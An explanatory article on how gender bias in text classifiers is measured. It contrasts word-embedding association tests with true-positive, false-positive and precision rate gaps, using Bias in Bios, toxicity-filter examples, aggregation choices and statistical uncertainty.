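# Error-rate gaps and word-embedding association tests as measures of gender bias in text classifiers

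## Two places to measure gender bias in a text classifier

A text classifier is a program that assigns a piece of writing to one of a fixed set of categories. Examples include spam filters and programs that flag abusive posts or sort CVs by profession. Researchers call a classifier gender-biased when it works differently for women and men, and they have looked for this bias in two places. Some examine the classifier's decisions, for example by comparing the shares of female and male surgeons that it correctly identifies as surgeons. Others examine the lists of numbers that represent words inside the program, where "nurse" may be closer to "she" than to "he".

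Testing the word embeddings takes far less work than testing the classifier's decisions, and for some years much of the research on bias relied on it. Whether we can infer much about the decisions from the result depends on how the classifier uses the embeddings, so it helps to follow one text through the whole process.

### From a biography to a decision

In *Bias in Bios*, De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019) collected 397,340 short English biographies from the web and trained classifiers to predict each person's occupation from a list of 28. The first sentence of each biography states the occupation, so the researchers removed that sentence and used the occupation as the correct answer. In their example, the classifier has to predict that Nancy Lee, an invented person, is a nurse from the remaining text, which mentions a degree from Lehigh University and experience with weight loss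 surgery, diabetes and patient support.

One version of their classifier looks up each word of a biography in a ready-made dictionary that assigns every word a vector, or list of numbers. It then averages the vectors of all the different words, position by position, so that a text of any length becomes a single vector of fixed length. Averaging discards word order and gives "she" and "Nancy" the same weight as "surgery" and "diabetes".

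Next comes a score. The method here is logistic regression, which multiplies each number in the text's vector by a weight and adds up the results along with a constant:

z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

The x's are the numbers in the vector. In training, the program adjusts the weights w and the constant b on thousands of biographies with known occupations until the scores fit the right answers as well as they can. The score z can be any number, so the function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ) converts it to a value between 0 and 1 that can serve as a probability. In the textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2025) work through a film review with a score of 0.833, which gives a probability of 0.70 that the review is favourable. The usual threshold is 0.5, so the review counts as favourable. If Nancy's text got the same score on the question "nurse or not?", the answer would be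 yes. A score of −0.5 would give a probability of about 0.38, and the answer would be no.

There is one such scorer for each of the 28 occupations, and the classifier normally picks the occupation with the highest score. But an evaluator can still treat each occupation as a separate yes/no question with four possible outcomes.

| | Classifier answers "nurse" | Classifier answers something else |
|---|---|---|
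| Person is a nurse | True positive | False negative |
| Person is not a nurse | False positive | True negative |

If the classifier labels Nancy, a nurse, as a physician, the error is a false negative for "nurse" and a false positive for "physician". For "nurse", the true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of nurses whom the classifier labels as nurses, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of non-nurses whom it labels as nurses. Lowering the threshold for the "nurse" label generally raises both rates, because the classifier then applies the label to more nurses and more non-nurses.

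The more harmful type of error depends on what the classifier is used for. *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of hiring software with more false negatives for women than for men, which rejects more qualified women than qualified men. In hate-speech detection, both types of error cause harm, because false positives censor harmless posts and false negatives let abuse reach the people it targets.

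### Words as vectors

The other place to look for bias is the dictionary of vectors. These vectors are called word embeddings, and they rely on the idea that words that appear in similar contexts tend to have similar meanings. Jurafsky and Martin illustrate this with "ongchoi", a borrowing from Cantonese. Someone who has seen the word only in sentences about garlic, rice and salty sauces, and has seen "spinach" and "chard" in similar sentences, will guess that it is a leafy green. A program can make a similar inference by counting which words appear near each other.

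Take just two counts for each word: how often it occurs near "pie" and how often near "computer". In a Wikipedia corpus that Jurafsky and Martin use, "cherry" gets (442, 2), "digital" gets (5, 1670) and "information" gets (5, 3325). Drawn as arrows on graph paper, "cherry" lies almost flat along the pie axis while the other two point almost straight up the computer axis. The arrow for "information" is twice as long as the one for "digital", but length mostly reflects how common a word is. The direction is what carries the meaning, and so the standard measure of closeness is the cosine of the angle between two arrows:

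cos(a, b) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂) / (length of a × length of b)

For "cherry" and "information", the numerator of the cosine is 442 × 5 + 2 × 3325 = 8,860. The vectors' lengths are about 442 and 3,325, which multiply to about 1.47 million, so the cosine is roughly 0.006. For "digital" and "information", the cosine is above 0.999. A cosine of 1 means that two vectors point the same way, 0 that they are at right angles, and −1 that they point in opposite directions.

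Embeddings used in practice have about 50 to 1,000 numbers per word, and the individual numbers have no clear interpretation. Word2vec, a widely used method, learns them by training a small classifier to predict whether one word is likely to occur near another. Training moves the vectors of actual neighbours closer together and pushes randomly chosen pairs apart. Developers keep only the vectors from this process and compare them by cosine, exactly as they would with the counts.

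This procedure does not separate what a word means from what people habitually write about it. If the training text often puts "nurse" near "she" and "her", their vectors will move closer together. Jurafsky and Martin describe a well-known 2016 result from word2vec embeddings of news text, in which subtracting "man" from "computer programmer" and adding "woman" gave a point whose closest occupation was "homemaker". Analogy arithmetic is imprecise (it tends to return one of the input words, so the user has to exclude those first), but plain cosines show stereotypes too. The Word Embedding Association Test, or WEAT, combines such cosines into one score, for instance by comparing how close career words and family words are to male and female words.

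Word2vec embeddings, like the fastText embeddings that De-Arteaga and colleagues used, are static, meaning that a word has one vector wherever it appears. Boleda (2026), in the encyclopedia article *Distributional Semantics*, illustrates the drawback with "mouse", which gets the same vector whether it refers to the animal or the computer device. Contextual embeddings avoid this. In BERT, a language model that Jurafsky and Martin (2026) describe in a later draft of their textbook, a word gets a new vector each time it occurs in a new context. Developers commonly build a classifier by adding a small scoring layer on top of such a model and training it on labelled examples. Today's large language models also use contextual vectors, although their lowest layer still holds something close to a static vector for each word. Contextual embeddings complicate the measurement of bias. A tester can inspect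 static vectors without any biographies to classify, but a contextual model has no single vector for "nurse", so the tester must first choose sentences to put the word in, and that choice can affect the result.

### Measuring vectors and measuring decisions

Intrinsic bias measures, such as WEAT, are applied to a model's internal representations. Extrinsic measures are applied to a system's output on its task. In Nancy's case, the intrinsic measurement comes at the beginning and uses only the dictionary, with no data about Nancy. The extrinsic measurement comes after the threshold, once the classifier has labelled many people whose real occupations and genders the tester knows. The averaging and the trained weights lie between the two measurements.

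De-Arteaga and colleagues (2019) measured bias in the classifier's predictions. Their simplest classifier, which recorded which words a biography contained and used no embeddings, recognised 71% of the male surgeons and 54.5% of the female ones, a TPR gap (women minus men) of −16.5 percentage points. They also removed first names, swapped gendered words such as "she" and "he" in each biography, and ran the classifiers again. The predicted occupation changed for 12.2% of the biographies with averaged embeddings and 5.5% with the simpler classifier. Gendered words therefore affect the predictions, but a swap test cannot separate the effect of the embeddings' geometry from that of the classifier's weights.

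Some extrinsic measures don't need correct labels. Orgad and Belinkov (2022), in *Choose Your Lenses*, separate measures of performance, such as the TPR gap, from measures of prediction, such as the difference between the probabilities that a language model gives to "he is an engineer" and "she is an engineer". The two sentences are equally correct, so a difference shows a leaning rather than an error. Rate gaps measure performance, so they require correct labels.

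### Two kinds of harm

People measure bias because they expect it to cause harm, which the literature usually divides into two kinds. Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues (2020), in *Language (Technology) is Power*, use the term allocational harm for cases where an automated system distributes resources or opportunities, such as credit or jobs, unfairly between social groups. A CV filter that passes over qualified women is an example. Representational harm occurs when a system depicts some groups less favourably than others, demeans them, or ignores their existence. A writing assistant that makes every nurse "she" and every surgeon "he" does this kind of harm, even if nobody loses a job over it. *Characteristics of Harmful Text* (2022) treats representational harms as a source of many allocational ones and as damaging in their own right.

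Orgad and Belinkov think extrinsic measures, which use a classifier's decisions, can detect both representational and allocational harms, while intrinsic measures, which use its vectors, can detect only representational harms, and only in some cases. *Your fairness may vary* (2021), a study of classifiers for toxic text, roughly pairs vectors with representational harms and decisions with allocational harms, a match Orgad and Belinkov consider poor.

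They seem to be right. In coreference resolution, the task of working out whom a pronoun refers to, most systems do worse on sentences where "she" is a developer than on sentences where "he" is. This difference in error rates is an extrinsic measure, but the harm lies mainly in repeating a stereotype.

A skewed vector may not be a harm in itself. In *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory*, Corvi, Washington and colleagues (2025) argue that definitions of representational harm often confuse what a system does with the effects of what it does. They locate the harm in the effects of a system's output, when that output helps to cement a harmful social hierarchy. They write about systems that generate text, but the distinction matters at least as much for classifiers, because hardly anyone reads a classifier's word vectors. On this view, finding the vector for "nurse" near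 the vector for "she" is a reason to look for harm in the effects of the classifier's output.

A company that tests its CV classifier in both places may get conflicting results. WEAT may find a strong stereotype in the embeddings even though the classifier recognises female and male engineers equally often. Or WEAT may find no stereotype, while the classifier misses one in three qualified women but only one in five qualified men. To decide whether to replace the embeddings or use the classifier at all, the company needs to know what each result means. Orgad and Belinkov find the gap in decisions easy to interpret, since it means that the system overlooks qualified women more often than qualified men. They call the consequences unclear when WEAT shows that male names are nearer to career words and female names are nearer to family words.

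### Why a cheap stand-in was attractive

Researchers still measure bias in the vectors largely because the data for a rate gap is hard to get. A tester needs a large set of texts, the correct label for each and the gender of the person concerned, with enough women and men in every category for the rates to be meaningful. Biographies are unusually easy to label because they state the occupation in the first sentence and refer to their subject as "he" or "she". De-Arteaga and colleagues could therefore extract both automatically, though they acknowledge that this left out people who fit neither pronoun. Tweets can't be labelled this way, so to study gender in English hate-speech detection, Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues labelled ten thousand of them by hand according to whether the target was male, female or neither. Orgad and Belinkov found that few of the existing datasets for gender bias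 had the labels that performance measures require.

WEAT requires word embeddings and a few short lists of words. One result might apply to many classifiers, because developers share embeddings freely. FastText alone offers pre-trained embeddings for 157 languages, and a small firm is likely to download a set and build on it. If testing the embeddings were enough to show whether every classifier that uses them is biased, nobody would need to collect labelled CVs for one system and labelled tweets for another.

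Measuring bias in the embeddings seems reasonable at first, because the classifier takes them as input. A stereotype in the embeddings should therefore affect the classifier's decisions, and removing it should help everything downstream. Blodgett and colleagues often met this reasoning when they surveyed 146 papers on bias in language technology, 54 of them concerned with embeddings. Papers would name stereotyping as the immediate problem and then point to a later injustice, typically in résumé screening, that they had not measured. Thirty of the 146 papers gave allocational harm as a motive, while four proposed a way to measure or reduce it.

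The argument leaves out the weights that a classifier learns from its own labelled examples. These weights determine how much each direction in the embedding space counts, and the classifier may not rely on the direction that a word test measures. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues wrote in 2020 that they knew of no earlier research confirming that less bias in the embeddings meant less bias in the application. When they tested this, they found no correlation that held reliably across tasks and languages.

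## How true-positive and false-positive rate gaps are defined and computed

Both rate gaps depend on three facts about each text: its correct label Y, the classifier's answer Ŷ and the gender G of the person concerned. With 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no", the gaps are:

TPR gap = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, G = woman) − P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, G = man)

FPR gap = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, G = woman) − P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, G = man)

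P stands for probability and the vertical bar means "among", so the first term is the probability of a "yes" among women for whom "yes" is the right answer. A tester estimates each probability by counting cases in a test set, and the estimate is unreliable when a group is small.

*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) proposed two fairness criteria that correspond to these gaps. Equal opportunity holds when the TPR gap is zero, and equalized odds holds when both gaps are zero. More generally, equalized odds requires Ŷ and G to be independent given Y, so that among people with the same correct label, the classifier's predictions have the same distribution for each gender. This definition also applies to classifiers with more than two classes.

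Comparing true-positive and false-positive rates was meant to replace an older criterion, demographic parity, which requires the classifier to say "yes" to the same share of women and men, whatever the correct answers are. A lender could meet that requirement by accepting creditworthy men and an equal percentage of women picked at random. Demographic parity can also rule out a perfect classifier. If a larger share of the men than of the women in a set of biographies are surgeons, a program that makes no mistakes will label a larger share of the men as surgeons and violate demographic parity, even though both of its rate gaps are zero.

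Measures similar to demographic parity are still in use. *Bayesian Learning to Select Fair Classifiers* (2026) reports such a gap for 16 open language models tested on 30,000 biographies from Bias in Bios. The gap is half the sum, over all occupations, of the absolute difference between the share of women and the share of men predicted to have each occupation. This formula does not use the correct occupations, so a smaller gap does not show that a model makes fewer mistakes about women. SmolLM2-1.7B had a smaller gap than Qwen2.5-0.5B (13.3% versus 28.3%), but it also predicted the correct occupation for fewer people (28.7% versus 47.1%).

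The criteria of Hardt and colleagues use only Y, Ŷ and G, so an outsider with labelled test cases can compute the gaps for a commercial system without seeing its weights. The gaps don't show how the system reached its decisions. Hardt and colleagues were thinking mainly of decisions such as loans and college admissions, where "yes" is the answer people want, so they thought it could be enough to equalise the TPR, giving everyone who would repay a loan the same chance of getting one. In a toxicity filter, "yes" means that a comment is removed, and a tester who looked only at the TPR would miss the harmless comments that are wrongly removed, which the FPR measures.

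### One filter, three gaps

Suppose that a website runs such a filter on 2,000 comments, half of them about women and half about men. The numbers are invented.

| | About women | About men |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 200 | 200 |
| Toxic comments flagged | 170 | 150 |
| Harmless comments | 800 | 800 |
| Harmless comments flagged | 120 | 40 |
| TPR | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| FPR | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Precision | 0.59 | 0.79 |

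The TPR and FPR gaps are both +0.10. The filter catches more of the abuse about women, but it also removes three times as much harmless writing about them. Someone who computed only one gap could correctly report either that the filter protects women better than men (TPR) or that it silences discussion of women (FPR).

The two gaps are the same size, but harmless comments outnumber toxic ones by four to one here, so the TPR gap amounts to 20 more toxic comments caught and the FPR gap to 80 more harmless ones wrongly flagged. Whether catching the extra toxic comments justifies the extra false positives is a judgment about how bad each error is.

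The last row of the table answers a different question. Precision is the share of flagged comments that really are toxic:

Precision gap = P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, G = woman) − P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, G = man)

The true-positive and false-positive rates are conditioned on the true label Y, whereas precision is conditioned on the filter's prediction Ŷ. Precision is the share of flagged comments that are actually toxic. For comments about women, 170 of the 290 flagged are toxic, a precision of 0.59. For men, it is 150 of 190, or 0.79, so the precision gap is −0.20. A moderator who reads only the flagged comments would notice this gap first, because about two in five flags on comments about women are false alarms, compared with about one in five for men.

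Equal precision is called predictive parity, though usage varies. According to *Fairness Metrics* (2020), some authors also require that the "no" answers be equally reliable for both groups. In the example, 96% of the unflagged comments about women are harmless, compared with 94% of those about men. This small gap favours women, so the stricter definition would add a second gap in the opposite direction to the first. A classifier generally can't satisfy every criterion at once. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017) proves that equal precision rules out equal error rates when the groups differ in their share of actual positives.

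The term "predictive parity" has caused some confusion in research on word embeddings. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues (2020) define it in their main text as a difference in precision. Their appendix gives that name to the formula for equal false-positive rates, but then says they measure it by precision. They report results for precision and recall (another word for the TPR), so a reader who trusts the appendix formula would mistake a finding about precision for one about false positives. In the invented filter, that reader would take the precision gap of −0.20 for the false-positive rate gap of +0.10. They also subtract in the other direction, taking the privileged group's score minus the underprivileged group's, so that a positive number means unfairness. With men as the privileged group, they would write the filter's precision gap as +0.20.

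### From many gaps to one number

A toxicity filter has one TPR gap and one FPR gap because it makes a single yes/no decision. A classifier of 28 occupations has 28 of each, one per occupation, and researchers usually combine them into a single figure to compare two classifiers.

How a paper computes true-positive and false-positive rate gaps can determine which classifier looks fairer. An invented example has two classifiers and three occupations, in which women make up 15%, 50% and 85% of the workers.

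| | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| TPR gap, surgeons (15% women) | −0.20 | +0.14 |
| TPR gap, journalists (50% women) | +0.02 | +0.12 |
| TPR gap, nurses (85% women) | +0.18 | +0.14 |
| Plain mean | 0.00 | +0.13 |
| Sum of absolute gaps | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Mean absolute gap | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Root mean square | 0.16 | 0.13 |
| Largest absolute gap | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| Correlation with share of women | 0.996 | 0.00 |

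The plain mean is useless here, since A's large gaps cancel out. Taking absolute values prevents this, but it makes A and B look equally biased and drops the direction of each gap. The root mean square squares the gaps, averages the squares and takes the square root:

RMS gap = √((gap₁² + gap₂² + … + gapₙ²) / n)

In *What's in a Name?*, Romanov, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2019) chose this summary because squaring gives more weight to large gaps, which they cared more about reducing. They also reported the largest gap as a worst-case measure.

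In *Fair Enough*, Han, Baldwin and Cohn (2023) describe these summaries as cases of the generalised mean, which raises each absolute gap to a power p, averages the results and takes the p-th root. With p = 1 this is the mean absolute gap, with p = 2 it is the root mean square, and as p grows without limit it approaches the largest gap. The choice of p therefore determines how much weight a few occupations with large gaps get relative to many with small ones. Han and colleagues ask researchers to report which summary they used, why they chose it, and how many people from each group are in each class of the test set.

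Some measures divide one group's rate by the other's instead of subtracting. Recognition rates of 0.95 and 0.90 differ by 0.05, and so do rates of 0.10 and 0.05. But in the second pair, the classifier recognises one group twice as often as the other, which the difference does not show.

The table's last row gives the Pearson correlation, which runs from −1 to 1, between each occupation's gap and its share of women. Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov (2022), in *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters*, used it alongside the sum of absolute gaps and explained that the two measure slightly different things. The sum shows how differently the model treats women and men, while the correlation shows whether its errors follow the existing division of labour, regardless of how large the gaps are. Classifier A does worse on women where women are rare and better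 where they are common, so its correlation is almost 1. If all its gaps shrank to a tenth of their size, the correlation would not change. Classifier B recognises women more often than men in every occupation, so its correlation of zero does not mean it is unbiased.

The correlation also depends on where the shares of women in each occupation come from. Orgad and colleagues took them from the training data for occupation prediction and from US labour statistics for coreference resolution. The same job can have quite different shares of women in a data set of web biographies and in the national workforce.

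Different summaries of TPR gaps can disagree about whether a debiasing method reduced bias. *Bi-directional Bias Attribution* (2026) reports two summaries for the language model Llama 3.1 on a cut-down version of Bias in Bios. The single TPR difference between men and women was 6.05 percentage points, and the root mean square of the gaps across occupations was 28.50 points. Gaps in opposite directions can cancel in the first figure but not in the second, although some of the 28.50 may be noise because the test set is smaller. One debiasing method in the comparison, abbreviated DDP, lowered the first figure to 5.72 but raised the second to 30.41.

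Scores with the same name may not be comparable. The "GAP" score in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026) is the mean of the squared gaps, without the square root. On that scale, classifier A would score 0.024 instead of 0.16. Its task is also easier, because the model chooses between two occupations rather than 28.

### Sums over identity terms

Research on toxic comments uses its own summary measures, which grew out of a problem with false positives. Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017) found in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* that early filters trained on Wikipedia discussion pages gave high toxicity scores to sentences such as "I am a gay man". The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic training comments but only 0.5% of all comments, so the filters had learned to associate it with toxicity.

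To measure this, they wrote sentence templates, some toxic and some harmless, and filled each with 51 identity terms, including "gay", "muslim", "female" and "male". This gave 77,000 test sentences, half of them toxic. They then compared the error rates for each term t with the rates for the whole test set:

False positive equality difference (FPED) = sum over all terms t of |FPR − FPRₜ|

False negative equality difference (FNED) = sum over all terms t of |FNR − FNRₜ|

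FNR is the false-negative rate, the share of toxic sentences that the filter misses, so it equals 1 − TPR. Perfect scores are zero.

Czarnowska, Vyas and Shah (2021), in *Quantifying Social Biases in NLP*, sorted 22 published measures by what they compare. The TPR gap compares two groups with each other, while FPED and FNED compare each group with a common background, in this case the whole test set. When two groups make up the whole test set, both methods give the same result apart from the sign. The overall rate is a weighted average of the two group rates, so it lies between them, and its distances from the two rates add up to the gap between them. In the invented comment filter, the overall FPR is 160 out of 1,600, or 0.10, so FPED is |0.10 − 0.15| + |0.10 − 0.05| = 0.10, which is also the size of the FPR gap.

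The sum grows with the number of groups. Dixon and colleagues reduced FPED from 74.13 to 52.94 by adding 4,620 harmless passages from Wikipedia articles to the training data, while FNED fell from 36.73 to 30.73. They trained each model ten times, and these totals seem to cover all ten runs, because 51 terms that each differ by at most 1 can't add up to more than 51 in a single run. If so, the average difference in FPR per term and run fell from about 0.15 to 0.10.

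Park, Shin and Fung (2018), in *Reducing Gender Bias in Abusive Language Detection*, applied the same formulas to two groups, male and female, using 576 pairs of sentences in which only the gendered word differed. They had noticed that a model trained on an existing data set labelled "You are a good woman" as sexist. One of their neural networks, trained on 18,000 tweets labelled for sexism, had an FPED of 0.263 and an FNED of 0.305. When they trained the same network on a more varied set of 60,000 abusive and ordinary tweets, the figures were 0.021 and 0.002. FPED and FNED use absolute values, so they don't show which gender has the higher error rate. Park and colleagues stated separately that the bias was always towards the female terms.

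Like the rate gaps, all these figures describe a classifier at only one threshold. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (2019) notes this shortcoming in such measures.

### Whose gender?

The formulas above all group texts by gender, but a text can involve several people. *Multi-Dimensional Gender Bias Classification* (Dinan, Fan and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes the gender of the person a text is about, the person it addresses and the person who wrote it. Its example "Hey, John, I'm Jane!" addresses a man and has a woman as its speaker, so a tester who looked only for gendered names would not know which group to count it in.

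In Bias in Bios, G is the gender of the person the biography describes. That person often wrote the text too, though De-Arteaga and colleagues say they can't be sure. Dixon and colleagues and Park and colleagues use the group a comment mentions, partly because websites seldom have information about who their commenters are. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues label tweets by the gender of the target.

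Studies of hate speech can also group texts by the author's gender. Huang, Xing and colleagues (2020), in *Multilingual Twitter Corpus and Baselines for Evaluating Demographic Bias in Hate Speech*, collected tweets in five languages and used face-analysis software to estimate each author's gender from the profile photo. The software agreed with human annotators on gender 94.4% of the time in a check of 50 users per language. The researchers deliberately avoided inferring gender from the tweets, because the classifier could react to the same words they had used to infer it, and the gap would then partly reflect how they had formed the groups.

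A gap means different things depending on whether posts are grouped by the gender of the author or of the target. When a woman posts an insult about a man, the tweet counts under women by author and under men by target. If posts are grouped by target, an FPR gap of +0.10 means that the filter removes a larger share of harmless posts about women than about men, though men may have written many of them. If they are grouped by author, the same gap means that it removes a larger share of the harmless posts women write. One filter could have gaps with opposite signs under the two groupings, so a figure for "gender bias in hate-speech detection" means little unless we know whose gender was used.

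### How Bias in Bios measured the gaps

Bias in Bios has become a standard test for TPR gaps. De-Arteaga and colleagues drew the biographies from 16 snapshots of the web taken between 2014 and 2018. They searched for lines that began with two capitalised words, as names do, followed by "is a" and a job title, and kept the 28 most frequent occupations. Professors are the largest group, with 118,400 biographies, and rappers the smallest, with 1,406. The median length is 72 tokens, counting both words and punctuation marks. The researchers used 65% of the biographies for training, 10% for tuning and 25% (99,335) for testing, with each occupation split in the same proportions.

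They built three kinds of classifier: a "bag of words" model, which only records which words occur; a model that averages the word embeddings; and a neural network that reads the embeddings in order, forwards and backwards, and weights each word by how much it should count towards the result. They trained each kind twice, once on the full text and once on scrubbed text, from which they had deleted the person's first name and the words "he", "she", "her", "his", "him", "hers", "himself", "herself", "mr", "mrs" and "ms".

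For every occupation, they then plotted the TPR gap (women minus men, as here) against the share of women. On the full text, the gap rose with the share of women. The classifiers recognised women less often than men in occupations with few women, and more often in occupations with many.

| Classifier | Full text | Scrubbed text |
|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 0.85 | 0.74 |
| Averaged embeddings | 0.86 | 0.71 |
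| Neural network | 0.82 | 0.74 |

These classifiers date from 2019 and are far simpler than today's language models, but the Llama 3.1 figures suggest that sizeable gaps within occupations persist. The direction of these gaps is troubling because they make an unequal occupation look even more unequal.

### Why the gaps compound

Women made up 14.6% of the surgeons in the test data. The full-text bag-of-words classifier had a TPR of 54.5% for female surgeons and 71% for male surgeons. If a recruiter ran it on 10,000 surgeons in the same proportions (1,460 women and 8,540 men), it would find about 796 of the women and 6,063 of the men. Women would then make up 11.6% of the 6,859 surgeons found.

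De-Arteaga and colleagues proved that this must happen whenever the gender in the minority also has the lower TPR. Let π be that gender's share of an occupation, T its TPR and T′ the TPR of the other gender. By Bayes' theorem, its share of the correctly recognised people is

πT / (πT + (1 − π)T′)

The denominator is the TPR for the whole occupation, a weighted average of T and T′. If T is smaller than T′, this average is larger than T, so the fraction is smaller than πT / T = π, which completes the proof. Any group with the lower TPR loses share in this way, whether or not it is a minority. The minority condition matters because a minority's loss compounds the existing imbalance, whereas a majority's loss would move the occupation closer to balance.

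The size of the effect is easier to see in the ratio of women to men, which changes by a factor of T / T′. For surgeons, this factor is 54.5 / 71, or 0.77, so the ratio falls from 0.171 to 0.131.

The imbalance can grow if each round of selection draws its candidates from the previous one. If the TPRs stayed fixed, women's share of the surgeons would drop from 14.6% to about 1.2% after ten rounds. De-Arteaga and colleagues ran a more careful simulation with the neural network, in which the TPR gap shifted with the share of women, and the imbalances again grew over time. The simulation assumes that everyone the classifier misses leaves the pool permanently and that no one new enters, so it is a better guide to the direction of the effect than to its speed.

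They connect this to an argument in political philosophy that we have a duty not to harm people through actions that draw on and add to past injustices against them. On that view, how wrong a gap is depends on why the occupation is unequal. A gap in surgery, where women's low numbers may reflect past discrimination, would be worse than an equal gap in an occupation that became unbalanced for innocent reasons, but the formula does not distinguish between the two.

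### What pronouns and names contribute

When De-Arteaga and colleagues swapped words such as "she" and "he" in the test biographies, the neural network's predictions changed for 4.6% of them. The share was slightly higher for the bag-of-words classifier and much higher for the classifier that used averaged embeddings.

The changes often followed stereotypes. Among people whose occupation the bag-of-words classifier recognised only after the swap, it had originally labelled 14.7% of the female rappers as models and 7.1% of the male paralegals as attorneys. For the female surgeons in this group, the most common of the listed mistakes were professor (4.8%) and physician (3.8%).

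A swap test shows what the classifier would predict if the same biography had "he" in place of "she". This may differ from what it would predict if the person were a man, since a man might have written a different biography. The result also depends on which words are swapped. A short list leaves words like "husband" and "mother" in place, while a long one can damage the text. Tokpo and Calders (2023), in *Model-based Counterfactual Generator for Gender Bias Mitigation*, ran a widely used word-swapping method with a longer list on these biographies, and a woman's "Bachelor and Masters of Accountancy" became "Spinster and Mistresses of Accountancy". When a swap damages the text like this, the prediction may change for reasons other than gender.

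Scrubbing reduced the TPR gaps and left the classifiers about as accurate as before. But large gaps remained in some occupations, and the correlations in the table above fell only to between 0.71 and 0.74.

Any real gap that remains after scrubbing shows that women's and men's biographies within an occupation still differ. The classifier uses only the scrubbed text, so if the biographies of female and male surgeons were statistically alike, it would recognise both at the same rate. De-Arteaga and colleagues confirmed the difference by training models to predict gender from scrubbed biographies. They used 21 occupations, with equal numbers of women and men in each, so that a guess based on occupation alone would be right half the time. The bag-of-words model was right 65.5% of the time and the neural network 68.2%. Women and men may describe themselves differently or specialise in different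 parts of the same occupation, but we can't tell which from the gaps.

The neural network's word weights give some idea of which words it relied on. In scrubbed biographies, the words that best predicted a person's gender were "women", "husband", "mother", "woman" and "female". The occupation classifier trained on scrubbed text gave "women" more weight in every occupation than the one trained on full text did, so it appears to have used other words as substitutes for the missing "she" and "he".

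De-Arteaga and colleagues also had the network trained on scrubbed biographies classify unscrubbed ones. It gave "she" even more weight than the network trained on unscrubbed biographies did, although the word never appeared in its own training biographies. The researchers attribute this to the embeddings, which supply a vector for "she" whether or not the word appears in the training biographies. In this case, something in the word vectors reached the classifier despite the scrubbing, although a large weight on a word doesn't prove that the word changed the decision.

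The word "women" also received some weight in occupations where the TPR gap was close to zero. De-Arteaga and colleagues conclude that a classifier can use gender information without producing a gap. They suggest that this information may help separate similar occupations with different proportions of women, such as physician and surgeon. The absence of a TPR gap therefore shows only that the classifier recognises women and men in an occupation equally often.

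## What a rate gap can show and what it misses

A classifier can be unfair despite a TPR gap near zero, or fair despite a large one. *KAISEN* (Roy, Girmachew and Chavan, 2026), a series of stress tests of fairness audits on synthetic patient data, points out that at least three situations can produce the same clean result: there is no disparity, the audit covered the wrong features, or the group was too small for a disparity to show.

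### Too few women to tell

Suppose a test set contains 40 female and 400 male surgeons, and a classifier recognises 28 of the women (70%) and 320 of the men (80%). The TPR gap is −0.10, but a different 40 women would have given a somewhat different figure. The standard error (SE) gives the typical size of this variation:

SE = √( T₁(1 − T₁)/n₁ + T₂(1 − T₂)/n₂ )

T₁ and T₂ are the TPRs for women and men, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of actual surgeons of each gender. *Shapley meets Rawls* (2026) uses the same approximation for each group's TPR. Here the two terms are 0.00525 and 0.0004, so the standard error is 0.075. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either way, from −0.25 to +0.05, so the classifier may be far worse at recognising female surgeons than male ones, or slightly better.

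Nearly all of the uncertainty comes from having only 40 women. Ten times as many men would lower the standard error only to 0.073, while ten times as many women would lower it to 0.030 and narrow the interval to between −0.16 and −0.04.

A measured gap of zero can be just as uninformative. If the classifier recognised 80% of each group, the confidence interval would extend 0.13 on either side of zero. The true gap would have to be about 0.19 for a standard significance test to detect it four times out of five.

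Larger tests don't have this problem. The full Bias in Bios test set has roughly 500 female surgeons, so the −16.5-point gap that De-Arteaga and colleagues found has a standard error of about 2.4 points, and chance can't plausibly explain a gap that large.

Summaries over many occupations can also make random variation look like bias. A single gap is about as likely to come out too high as too low, but most summaries take absolute values or squares, so errors in opposite directions add up instead of canceling. For example, if the test set has 40 women and 400 men in each of 28 occupations, and women and men have the same true TPR of 0.80, the mean absolute gap would still come out at about 0.05 and the root mean square gap at about 0.07.

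Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, found this upward bias in every summary of group differences they examined. They showed that the excess in the variance of the groups' rates equals the average squared standard error, so a tester can estimate and subtract it. The same subtraction works for the root mean square gap if the tester makes it before taking the root.

Confidence intervals are often computed with the bootstrap, which recalculates a measure on many random resamples of the data. But resampling adds noise. When Lum and colleagues simulated 100 groups with identical true performance, the 95% bootstrap intervals for the variance between groups never included the correct value, zero. After they corrected for noise from both the original sampling and the resampling, the intervals included zero more than 99% of the time. For a classifier that predicts income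 from US census data, the uncorrected intervals indicated definite TPR differences between racial groups and between age groups, while the corrected ones were compatible with no difference.

Training adds more variation, which the formula above omits because it treats the classifier as fixed. In *Are fairness metric scores enough to assess discrimination biases in machine learning?* (2023), Jourdan, Loubes and colleagues drew 50 random samples from Bias in Bios at each of four sizes, from 10,000 to 120,000 biographies. They trained DistilBERT, a smaller relative of BERT, on 70% of each sample and tested it on the rest. A sample of 10,000 contained 51 female surgeons, so only about 15 were in the test set. The TPR gap for surgeons was usually negative, but in some of the smaller samples it was positive. A company with only one of those samples could have concluded that its model favoured female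 surgeons.

For small data sets, Jourdan and colleagues recommend the demographic parity gap, which varied less than the TPR gap but measures something different. Their other advice, to train several models and report the spread, is more useful.

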